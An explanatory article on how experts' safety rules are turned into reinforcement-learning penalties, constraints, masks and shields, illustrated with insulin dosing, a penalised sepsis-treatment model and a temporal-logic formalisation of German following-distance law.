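# Turning experts' safety rules into reward penalties in reinforcement learning

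## Reinforcement learning, expert safety rules and four ways to encode them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. Nobody tells the program which action was right, so the reward is its only feedback. Training changes the program to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method to play games, control robots and cool data centres, and researchers are trying it in driving and medical treatment.

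Doctors, engineers and traffic authorities had written safety rules for these fields long before learning programs arrived. For a program to follow one of these rules, someone has to translate it into a form that training can use. The simplest way, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to subtract points from the reward whenever the program breaks the rule. This penalty is easy to write, but the program may still break the rule if doing so earns more points than it loses. There are three common alternatives, and a small example can show where each one acts.

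### An agent that doses insulin every four hours

For a hospital patient with diabetes who is not eating, the American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024) advises checking blood glucose every four to six hours and giving rapid- or short-acting insulin at the same interval to correct high readings. Suppose a program, the agent, chooses the correction dose. Every four hours it receives the latest reading and picks 0, 2, 4 or 6 units.

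The state is the information the agent has when it chooses an action, such as the glucose reading, the insulin still working from earlier injections and the feeding schedule. In theory the state includes everything relevant to what happens next, but in a hospital it never quite does. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the state in treatment problems as an imperfect record of the patient's condition. The designer decides how many variables to include. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated insulin agent 14 numbers, while *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug choice after stroke, used 421 clinical features.

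The action is the dose. The reward could be one point if the next reading falls between 100 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the association's goal for most patients outside intensive care, and zero otherwise. The policy is the learned mapping from states to actions. It often assigns each action a probability, such as 60% for no insulin, 30% for 2 units and 10% for other doses in a given state. An episode is one hospital stay.

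Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode. Usually later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, can change which dose is preferred. Suppose the reading is 260. Six units would bring the next reading into range but make the two after it too low, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0. Four units would work more slowly, giving 0, 1, 1. The smaller dose has the higher discounted total when γ is 0.9 (1.71 against 1) but the lower one when γ is 0.5 (0.75 against 1). The length of the time step also affects how much later rewards count. The stroke study set γ to 0.99. With four-hour steps, that value leaves a reward one week away with about two thirds of its weight; with one-hour steps, it leaves less than a fifth. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning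 for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) concerns this choice of step length.

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

### How the agent learns, and from what

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each decision it nudges the estimate towards what happened:

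$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here s′ is the next state and α sets the size of each update. The policy is then to pick the dose with the highest Q. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run a batch of episodes, compare the return that followed each dose with the expected return in that state, and raise the probability of the doses that did better. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the Q estimates or the dose probabilities. Both methods treat a forbidden dose like any other action, giving it a Q estimate or a probability.

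The agent's experience can come from a simulator or from stored records, and safety rules work differently in each case. In a simulator, the agent can give the forbidden dose thousands of times and receive the penalty while harming only a virtual patient. It can't do this with real patients. According to *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), a clinical policy must usually be learned from records of past care alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

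Records contain only the treatments clinicians chose. If no doctor in the data gave insulin to a patient with low glucose, the agent has no example of the forbidden dose, and the penalty is never applied in training. Its estimate for that dose is then a guess extrapolated from patients with higher readings. Doctors also treat sicker patients differently, which makes it hard to separate a treatment's effect from the reasons for giving it. The stroke study used a registry of 129,000 patients to train five offline methods and scored them on a common reward. It found no positive evidence that any of them improved on the physicians.

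### Hard constraints and preferences

Expert documents contain both hard constraints, which must not be broken for any gain in performance, and preferences, which a sensible person weighs against other goals. The two sometimes appear in neighbouring sentences.

In medicine, *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)*, a German-language guideline, tells staff to correct glucose below 70 mg/dL with fast-acting carbohydrate before giving insulin. This rule could be a hard constraint. The target range is a preference, since the American Diabetes Association recommends aiming for 100 to 180 mg/dL "if it can be achieved without significant hypoglycemia" (dangerously low glucose). According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the association's 2026 edition still starts treatment at 180. The priority on avoiding low glucose follows trials that lowered critically ill patients' glucose to 80–110 mg/dL. In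 those trials, low-glucose episodes became 10 to 15 times as frequent and mortality was slightly higher, 27.5% against 25%.

Robots have both kinds of limits too. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the torque limit on a robot's motors as an example of a rule that must hold at every step, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. A target speed is usually a softer limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) cites a minor velocity overshoot as a violation a system can recover from.

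Britain's Highway Code marks the difference with capital letters. According to its *Introduction*, a driver who disobeys a "MUST" rule commits a criminal offence. Disobeying a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, though a court may use it to establish liability. Under Rule H2, for example, drivers MUST give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing and should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross.

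Engineers use the word "constraint" more loosely. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sets out three levels of safety, in which the system guarantees that the constraint is met, meets it with a stated probability, or merely encourages meeting it. It is easy to move to a weaker level without noticing. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a tool for catching mistakes in optimisation models written by language models, lists this as a separate error, in which a rule that must be satisfied becomes a preference that can be violated for a penalty. In its example, a chemical plant's intermediate tank must never fall below a safety stock. If the model only penalises the shortfall in its objective, with too small a weight, the optimal plan lets the tank fall below that level to save on production.

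### One dosing rule, encoded four ways

The example rule for the insulin agent is to give no correction insulin while the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL. The rule covers only correction doses because the American Diabetes Association wants hospitals to make sure that nobody withholds slow-acting basal insulin from people with type 1 diabetes. The cost c(s, a) equals 1 when the reading is below 70 and the correction dose is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

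Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 68 mg/dL, and a policy gives no insulin with probability 0.6, 2 units with probability 0.3 and 4 units with probability 0.1. The policy might give insulin here because a tube feed is about to restart, and in training a dose at this moment kept later readings in range.

A reward penalty changes the number the agent learns from:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - p\,c(s,a)$$

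With p = 3 and no discounting, giving the forbidden dose still increases the total reward whenever it adds more than three in-range readings to the stay, and there are six readings a day. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) makes the same point about a robot with a penalty of 100 for each collision. The robot may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere is larger than the penalty, or if its estimates are wrong. The penalty is part of the reward, so it shapes the policy only during training. At the bedside no penalty is applied and nothing blocks a forbidden dose, so avoiding one depends entirely on what the policy learned. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of heating control, gives both a hard and a soft version of its comfort rule. The hard version minimises energy use subject to zero violation at every step. The soft version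 drops that condition and adds a weighted violation term to the energy use being minimised.

A constrained MDP keeps the cost out of the reward and sets a limit on it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many episodes, so the limit applies to the average stay. With d = 0.1, again without discounting, the policy may give one forbidden dose in every tenth stay, or ten in a single stay out of a hundred. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that meeting an expected budget does not make any individual run safe. Setting d to zero would in theory restore the hard rule, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But training estimates the average from a finite number of episodes, and the usual methods reach the limit by adjusting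 a penalty weight during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven types of limit, from a cap on expected total cost to a cap that must hold at every step with probability 1.

An action mask removes the forbidden doses before the policy chooses:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,(1 - c(s,a))$$

At 68 mg/dL, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0. The size of the reward for breaking the rule no longer matters, because the agent cannot select the dose.

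A shield sits outside the policy, between its choice and the world:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } c(s,a)=0 \\ \text{a permitted replacement} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy still proposes insulin four times in ten. The shield blocks the order and sends "no insulin" instead, perhaps with a request for carbohydrate. It leaves permitted actions unchanged, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this in the formal definition. Some designs use projection, which replaces a bad action with the nearest one that a model predicts to be safe. The terms "shield" and "mask" overlap in the literature. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield and then applies it as a mask.

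### When the rule holds, and who can tell

Bista lists safety during training, after deployment and under disturbances as separate properties. An encoding of a safety rule can provide one without the others, so whether a system obeys the rule depends on when it is checked.

An agent trained with a penalty learns the rule by breaking it. In one grid-world test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent received 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, it ended up with a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but they rule the method out on a hospital ward or a road unless something else blocks the unsafe action.

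After training, the penalty no longer applies, and the finished policy may not keep the rule. Krasowski and colleagues observe that methods of this kind usually converge to a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee.

Unfamiliar situations are harder still. Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on one simulated patient per group, then tested them on new patients. The algorithms had to keep glucose in range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight met both requirements on average for the training patients, but none did for the new patients, and time in range for those seven fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The test was a simulation, and the limits were clinical averages rather than a ban on a particular dose, but the new patients differed from the training patients only in ordinary ways, such as insulin sensitivity.

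Rules also differ in who can check them. The dosing rule is unusually easy to check, because a pharmacist with the glucose log and the insulin orders could audit it in an afternoon. A rule about outcomes, such as "glucose must not fall below 70 in the next four hours", requires a prediction of how the patient's body will respond. Krasowski and colleagues state that hard guarantees require a model that covers the safety-relevant behaviour of the system.

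The encoding also determines what people can inspect. A penalty changes the weights of a network, and the only way to find out what the agent learned is to run it many times in the situations where it might fail. A shield has thresholds that a clinician can read. The shield that Kwon and colleagues built blocks all insulin when glucose is below 60 mg/dL and, to avoid over-correcting, does not intervene between 60 and 80. For the patient at 68, it therefore leaves the dose to the learned policy, although the hospital guideline calls for carbohydrate before insulin in that range.

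## How four sepsis safety rules became a 30-point penalty

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. It can lower blood pressure dangerously, so intensive care doctors give intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood and too much also damages them, but doctors disagree on the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program, the AI Clinician, to recommend doses of both. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) checked the program against four safety rules and retrained it with a penalty for breaking them.

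### The system before the rules

The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Its designers cut each record into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to sort the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, with each group treated as one state. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The only reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days, or minus 100 if the patient died.

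No rule stopped the AI Clinician from recommending a dose that was wrong for the patient. As one precaution, the designers removed choices that clinicians had rarely made in a given state. Komorowski (2019), in *Machine learning approaches to optimise the management of patients with sepsis*, a doctoral thesis on the system, reports that without this step it would have recommended vasopressors about 70% of the time instead of about 30%. But a treatment that is common in a group of patients can still be dangerous for some of them.

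### Four rules and their thresholds

The 2022 team, from Imperial College London and the University of York, followed a York method for finding hazards in machine learning systems and tracing them to safety requirements. According to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by two of the researchers, Yan Jia noticed that the system had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The team's clinicians then described four such decisions, choosing extreme cases of giving too little or too much because nobody knows the ideal dose.

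All four rules use mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury. Two also use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a sign of how full the circulation is.

| Rule | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
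| Low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| High pressure | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Missing fluid | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Excess fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

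The last column adds up to 22,489, but the paper's total for all four rules is 21,489. One decision can break two rules, so double counting may explain the gap, though Festor and colleagues do not say so.

The blog post calls these treatments "unquestionably dangerous", yet clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes, but others may have been sensible. Festor and colleagues found that patients with untreated low pressure tended to be less ill, with lower organ failure scores and less lactate in the blood (high lactate is a warning sign in sepsis). They suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because the patient was otherwise fairly well.

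### Thirty points against a life

The team retrained the system with Q-learning, subtracting points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four descriptions. Here the records contained more than 21,000 forbidden actions, so the penalty could affect what the system learned.

The team settled on a penalty of 30 points by trial and error, and describes it as "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". In other words, the researchers checked that the penalty changed what the system recommended, but they did not set a maximum number of violations for the new policy.

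In the original system, survival and death were 200 points apart. The 2022 paper does not repeat those figures, but it estimates the original policy's value at 99.5, which fits a maximum of 100. On that scale, ignoring discounting, the 30-point penalty for one violation equals the loss from a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. If an unsafe action appears to improve survival by more than that, recommending it still yields a higher expected reward.

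A 30-point penalty is small enough that the system may still break a rule once, but over a long stay the penalties can outweigh the patient's survival. Seven violations subtract 210 points, so a patient whose low blood pressure went untreated for seven steps and who then survived would give a return of −110. That is worse than the −100 for a patient who died without any violation, and no clinician would rank the two outcomes that way.

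### What changed after retraining

Festor and colleagues counted unsafe decisions across 984,269 decision points. Clinicians made 21,489 (2.2%). For the same patients, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version recommended 18,929 (1.9%).

The paper emphasises the 12% reduction from the clinicians' total, but the original system achieved more than half of that reduction without the penalty. Adding the penalty removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, about 6% of those the original system made.

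Counting violations as a share of all decision points also makes them look rarer than they are, because at most 16% of those points met any of the four conditions and the system could not have broken a rule at the rest. The counts come from the data used for training, so they don't show how well the system would do with new patients. The researchers only compared the system's recommendations with patient records, without treating anyone on its advice, so they can't tell what would have happened to a patient whose treatment followed that advice from one step to the next.

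According to the paper's abstract, the retrained model "shows enhanced safety". By the authors' measure it does, making fewer unsafe choices than either the doctors who treated these patients or the earlier version. That's a reasonable comparison for a system that advises a doctor in a field with no agreed best treatment. The retrained policy's estimated value was also close to the original's, 90 against 99.5, though the two figures can't be compared directly because the penalties lower the first one.

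The abstract also says that the team changed the reward "to satisfy our safety constraints", but 18,929 recommendations did not satisfy them. The paper describes safety constraints as limits on the actions available to the system, but a penalty leaves every action available. Its discussion suggests tuning the penalty to reach a satisfactory trade-off between performance and safety. That treats the four rules as preferences, even though the clinicians picked them because the treatments they forbid seemed obviously dangerous. The paper does call its approach "necessary but not sufficient" and the original system a proof of concept.

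### Why most of the unsafe recommendations remained

Festor and colleagues do not explain why so many violations remained despite the penalty, so any explanation is a guess. The simplest is that 30 points was too little. If the patients whose low blood pressure went untreated were often the healthier ones, many of them will have lived, and "no treatment" will look like a good choice in the records. The penalty would then have to outweigh that apparent benefit.

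The way the system groups patients may matter more. In the 2018 design, every patient in a state gets the same recommendation, so the system can follow a rule about blood pressure only if the states separate patients by blood pressure. Komorowski shows that the states did not always do this. One state had an average MAP of 70 but included a patient at 54, who would fall under the low-pressure rule. In the thesis's ranking of how much each measurement helped decide a patient's state, urine output and fluid intake came first. White cell count, chloride, sodium and weight all ranked above systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat), and MAP was not in the top ten.

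Grouping also dilutes the penalty. If 5% of the untreated patients in a state have a MAP below 55, the penalty applies only to them, so it lowers the average value of "no treatment" for the whole group by just 1.5 points. An apparent survival benefit of less than one percentage point would cancel it. A much larger penalty could force the system to treat the whole group, but then the other 95% would get drugs for a problem they do not have.

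The paper's retrained system recommended more low doses of vasopressor, which would fit this explanation. The paper suggests that the system may have been correcting untreated low blood pressure. Any dose, however small, satisfies the low-pressure rule as written, so giving everyone in a mixed group a low dose would avoid the penalty, whether or not it was enough for the patients who needed it.

The 2022 version may not have used the same groups. The paper mentions 25 actions but doesn't give the number of states in its main text. It has 984,269 decision points, far more than the 187,232 four-hour steps in the thesis's training set, so the team probably used shorter steps. The dose levels also seem to have changed, since the highest vasopressor level began at 0.45 µg/kg/min in the thesis, while the 2022 rule treats doses above 0.65 as the maximum.

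A third possibility is that the system sometimes had no safe action to choose. Removing rare choices left the 2018 system with very few options in some states. In one state the thesis describes, it could recommend only no treatment or a low dose of vasopressor. If the retrained system kept this restriction, every remaining option in some states may have broken a rule for some patient, and no penalty could have fixed that.

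Retraining with much larger penalties would help distinguish these explanations. If violations kept falling, 30 points was too small. If they levelled off well above zero, the states or the available actions were probably the obstacle.

### What the penalty left out

Doctors have no agreed blood pressure at which danger begins, so Festor and colleagues tested a range of thresholds in their first comparison. The original system made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians under every rule except the one on missing fluid. A penalty, however, has to use a single threshold. Under the low-pressure rule, a MAP of 54 triggers the full 30-point penalty and a MAP of 56 triggers none. A MAP of 35 is a far more serious emergency than 54, but it triggers the same penalty.

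Fixed thresholds can also miss bad advice. The thesis describes a group of patients in the 2018 system with an average MAP of about 100 and 20 litres of accumulated fluid. The system recommended a vasopressor at 0.27 µg/kg/min and 946 mL of fluid over four hours, or about 237 mL an hour, which Komorowski calls unexpected. He attributes it to records that ended 48 hours after the estimated onset of sepsis, so a patient still on high doses at the end could appear to go straight from treatment to survival. Both doses fall below the 2022 limits of 0.65 µg/kg/min and 240 mL an hour, so this advice would have drawn no penalty.

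The low-pressure penalty also applies to every low reading, even when the drop is brief, although the paper's reason for the rule is that *sustained* untreated low pressure leads to organ failure and death. All four rules carry the same 30-point penalty, but the paper gives no reason to think that breaking them is equally serious.

The rules also forbid treatments that are right for some patients. After bleeding around the brain, arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal so that blood still gets through. Some patients with traumatic brain injury also need high blood pressure. The penalty counts these treatments as violations because the records don't reliably show why a doctor chose them. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but acknowledges that some dying patients stayed in the data. Their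 doctors may have deliberately left low blood pressure untreated, which the penalty also counts as a violation.

Another problem with the rules on missing and excess fluid is that CVP is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient has. The paper acknowledges this, and uses CVP because the data had no closer measure. It also names hazards that it does not encode, such as giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients with heart failure.

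Finally, the penalty does not set an acceptable number of violations. A hospital reading the paper can see that the retrained system made fewer unsafe recommendations, but it has no limit for judging whether 18,929 is few enough.

### The AI Clinician since 2022

Later work has mostly examined how doctors use the system's advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studies how the system's recommendations affect prescriptions and describes the 2018 design, which has 750 states and four-hour steps.

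The researchers also moved towards hospital trials. According to the registration text on the website Syfrah, a first study ran the system in "shadow mode", showing its output to off-duty clinicians so that it could not affect care. A second was to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry record for that study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists 64 planned participants and a planned completion date of June 2023. In June 2026 it still listed the study's status as unknown and had not been updated since the planned start date.

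*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch unsafe advice. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a screen of recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the results do not show how often the AI Clinician gives bad advice. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a second opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues warn that subtler errors might get through more often. Two junior doctors who had rejected unsafe advice changed their minds when a researcher playing the bedside nurse argued for it.

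## Writing an expert's rule as a condition a computer can check

All four encodings start from a test that takes recorded variables and returns "broken" or "not broken". For the insulin rule, this test took one line because the expert's sentence included a measurement and a threshold. Most rules need more work. For example, German traffic law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. The law gives no distance in metres for cars, so someone has to choose one before training can begin.

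### Six forms of rule

The insulin rule forbids an action in a particular state, so a computer can check it from a single decision. Other rules forbid a state, set a budget or depend on the order of events. Some encodings suit each kind better than others.

| Form | Example | Reward penalty | Constrained MDP | Mask or shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | No correction insulin below 70 mg/dL | Puts a price on each violation | Limits the average number of violations | Blocks the action |
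| Forbidden state | Glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL | Applies once it has happened | Limits the average time spent there | Needs a model of which actions lead there |
| Cumulative budget | No more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | Puts a price on the excess | Limits the average across patients | Works for each patient if the state includes the running total |
| Probability limit | Severe low glucose in at most 1 stay in 100 | Sets no limit | Works, but may be too strict | Needs the probability of each outcome |
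| Sequence over time | Restore the gap within 3 seconds of a cut-in | Needs a timer in the state | Needs a timer in the state | Needs a timer and has to look ahead |
| Priority between rules | Cross a solid line only to avoid a collision | Approximates the order with weights | Sets one limit per rule, with no order | Can apply the rules one at a time, in order |

A constrained MDP can handle a limit on the probability of any violation because that probability is never larger than the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use. Without discounting, capping the expected number at 0.01 keeps the probability at or below 1%. The cap may be much stricter than the expert intended. If low readings come in runs of ten and each reading counts as a violation, the cap allows such a run in only one stay in a thousand, while the expert's limit would allow one in a hundred.

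Rules about sequences require memory, but a standard reward depends only on the latest step, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. On its own, such a reward cannot distinguish a car that has been too close for one second from one that has been too close for ten. Designers can add a timer to the state or use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which stage of a sequence the agent has reached and sets the reward to match.

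Another option is temporal logic, a notation for stating when something must be true, such as "always" or "within three seconds". According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), it can express conditions on endless sequences, which reward machines cannot. This advantage matters little for drives and hospital stays, which end. In the basic versions of temporal logic, a formula is either true or false for a whole episode, so a car that is too close for a tenth of a second gets the same result as one that tailgates all the way. A variant called signal temporal logic also gives a number for how well a car satisfies a rule, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) lists studies that apply it to driving. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and concluded that none was both the most expressive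 and easy to optimise.

### The following-distance rule as a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich turn the legal rule on following distance into a formula. They started from section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first rewrote the rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it. In this version, a car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, so that it would hit none of them if they suddenly stopped. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has a fixed time to restore the safe distance.

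The researchers then defined each term as a test on positions, speeds and lanes. A cut-in, for example, occurs when a vehicle is in more than one lane, shares a lane with the following car and is heading towards it. The safe distance is the follower's braking distance minus the leader's, plus the distance the follower covers before it reacts:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l} + v_f\,t_r$$

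Here v is speed, b is maximum deceleration and t_r is the follower's reaction time. The subscripts f and l stand for the follower and the leader. The paper uses a maximum deceleration of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, the follower's braking distance is 65.2 metres and the leader's is 62.1 metres. The follower also travels 10.8 metres before it starts braking, so the safe distance is about 14 metres.

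The last step joins the tests into one formula:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,\,3\,\text{s}]}\big(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big) \Rightarrow \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\Big)$$

**G** means "at every moment", **O** means "at some moment in the last three seconds" and **P** means "at the previous moment". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "implies". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening at the previous moment. The full formula means that whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the gap must be larger than the safe distance.

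Suppose a car doing 130 km/h pulls in 8 metres ahead of another at the same speed. The exception suspends the rule for three seconds. If the follower brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the gap grows to 10 metres in two seconds. By then the follower is also slower, which cuts the safe distance to about 6 metres, so it complies one second before the exception ends. But the formula requires nothing during the three seconds, so the follower could instead hold its speed for two seconds and then brake hard.

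To use the formula in training, a designer can drop the outer **G**, check the rest at every time step and record a cost of 1 whenever it is false. The state must then include the time since the last cut-in began. Such formulas can also filter decisions. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model ranks possible driving actions, and a checker discards those that fail a combined test of safety and formalised traffic rules.

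### One sentence, many distances

Fourteen metres is about three car lengths. German courts and authorities expect far more, according to Haufe's legal handbook entry *Sicherheitsabstand* ("safe distance"). *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022) also differs, checking the same German sentence with a three-second rule.

| Reading of the rule | Gap at 130 km/h |
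|---|---|
| Formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, both cars at the same speed | 14 m |
| Gap below which a one-month driving ban is normal | 19.5 m |
| Distance covered in 0.8 seconds; a Cologne court treats less as endangering others | 29 m |
| Gap below which fines begin | 32.5 m |
| Distance covered in 1.5 seconds, the minimum on fast roads for courts in Cologne and Düsseldorf | 54 m |
| Half the speedometer reading, in metres, the usual rule of thumb | 65 m |
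| Distance covered in three seconds | 108 m |

A driver who kept exactly to the formula could therefore expect a one-month ban. The formula's physics may still be right. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. With one second, which is closer to a human driver's, it would give 39 metres. Even by the lenient 0.3-second standard, only 62.9% of more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways complied. One reason may be that the formula must hold at every moment, so a brief lapse counts as a violation.

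An example in *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking road safety rules, instead requires the time to collision to be above two seconds. Two cars at the same speed will not collide unless one changes speed, so they pass this test at any gap, even five metres at 130 km/h.

The cut-in exception is just as unsettled. According to Haufe, Germany's Federal Court of Justice holds that a driver is not at fault for a temporary shortfall, for example after the car ahead brakes suddenly or changes lane. Courts disagree on what "temporary" means. A court in Hamm required a shortfall of at least three seconds or 140 metres for a violation, and others require 150 to 200 metres, while courts in Koblenz and Oldenburg treat even a brief shortfall as a violation. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reports that a draft EU regulation uses different numbers, counting a cut-in once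 the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. An automated car has to avoid the collision only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

Even a speed limit leaves choices to the programmer who turns it into code. For the paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, researchers asked 52 programmers to automate speeding tickets. Each worked alone, using a car's recorded speed over an hour-long commute, according to the blog Practical Ethics. Robohub, reporting on the conference talk, notes that even simple rules like this one needed unexpected thought. For example, a programmer could count each continuous period above the limit as a violation, or each reading above it. At ten readings a second, a minute of speeding is one violation by the first method and 600 by the second.

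### What the formula leaves out

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that lawmakers often leave rules vague on purpose so that courts can judge cases when evidence is lacking. Section 4(1) requires a sufficient distance only "as a rule", which allows for unlisted exceptions. The Munich formula omits those words and allows only one exception, for cut-ins.

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, in workshop proceedings edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), tried to make the vagueness explicit. Working with a carmaker and a law firm, they could name some exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or pulling away after waiting in traffic, but not all. So they wrote each rule as two conditions, one for clear compliance and one for clear violations. In their example, a car outside a convoy that follows too closely at more than 10 m/s (36 km/h) clearly breaks the rule. At lower speeds, it meets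 neither condition, so the case is unclear. Someone designing a reward penalty must still decide whether to subtract points at each step, even in unclear cases.

The team identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, but only 62% of those completely. The rest relied on terms the team could define only partly or not at all, and about half of these terms were vague legal concepts. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists work on selected German rules for motorways, dual carriageways and intersections, and on marine law.

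Some quantities a rule depends on are hard to measure. Westhofen and colleagues note that stopping distance varies with tyres, road surface, weather and temperature. The Munich team used one fixed braking value for the following car. If worn tyres cut that car's braking from 10 to 7 m/s², the safe distance at 130 km/h rises from 14 metres to 42. Calculating the safe distance also requires knowing how hard the vehicle ahead can brake.

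The formula also omits the reason for the rule, which is to prevent rear-end collisions. A driver who understands this may leave extra room when a lorry is close behind, in order to brake gently, but the formula has no term for the vehicle behind. Still, knowing the reason is not enough to work out every exception. Drivers accused of following too closely sometimes argue that a tailgater pushed them forward. In a decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), a Bavarian court said that this is normally no excuse if the car ahead did not suddenly brake or change lane.

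In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Immler (2020) prove that their checkers correctly apply a mathematical definition of safe distance. The proof rules out a class of programming errors, but it can't show that the definition matches what the law means. They point out that the Vienna Convention does not define how large a safe distance is.

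### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Rules also conflict, and a list of formulas does not specify which one takes priority. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may have to choose between hitting it and crossing a solid line. Maierhofer and colleagues deal with one conflict by adding an exception to the rule against abrupt braking, so that a car may brake abruptly when it is too close to the vehicle ahead. Such exceptions soon become unmanageable when there are many rules.

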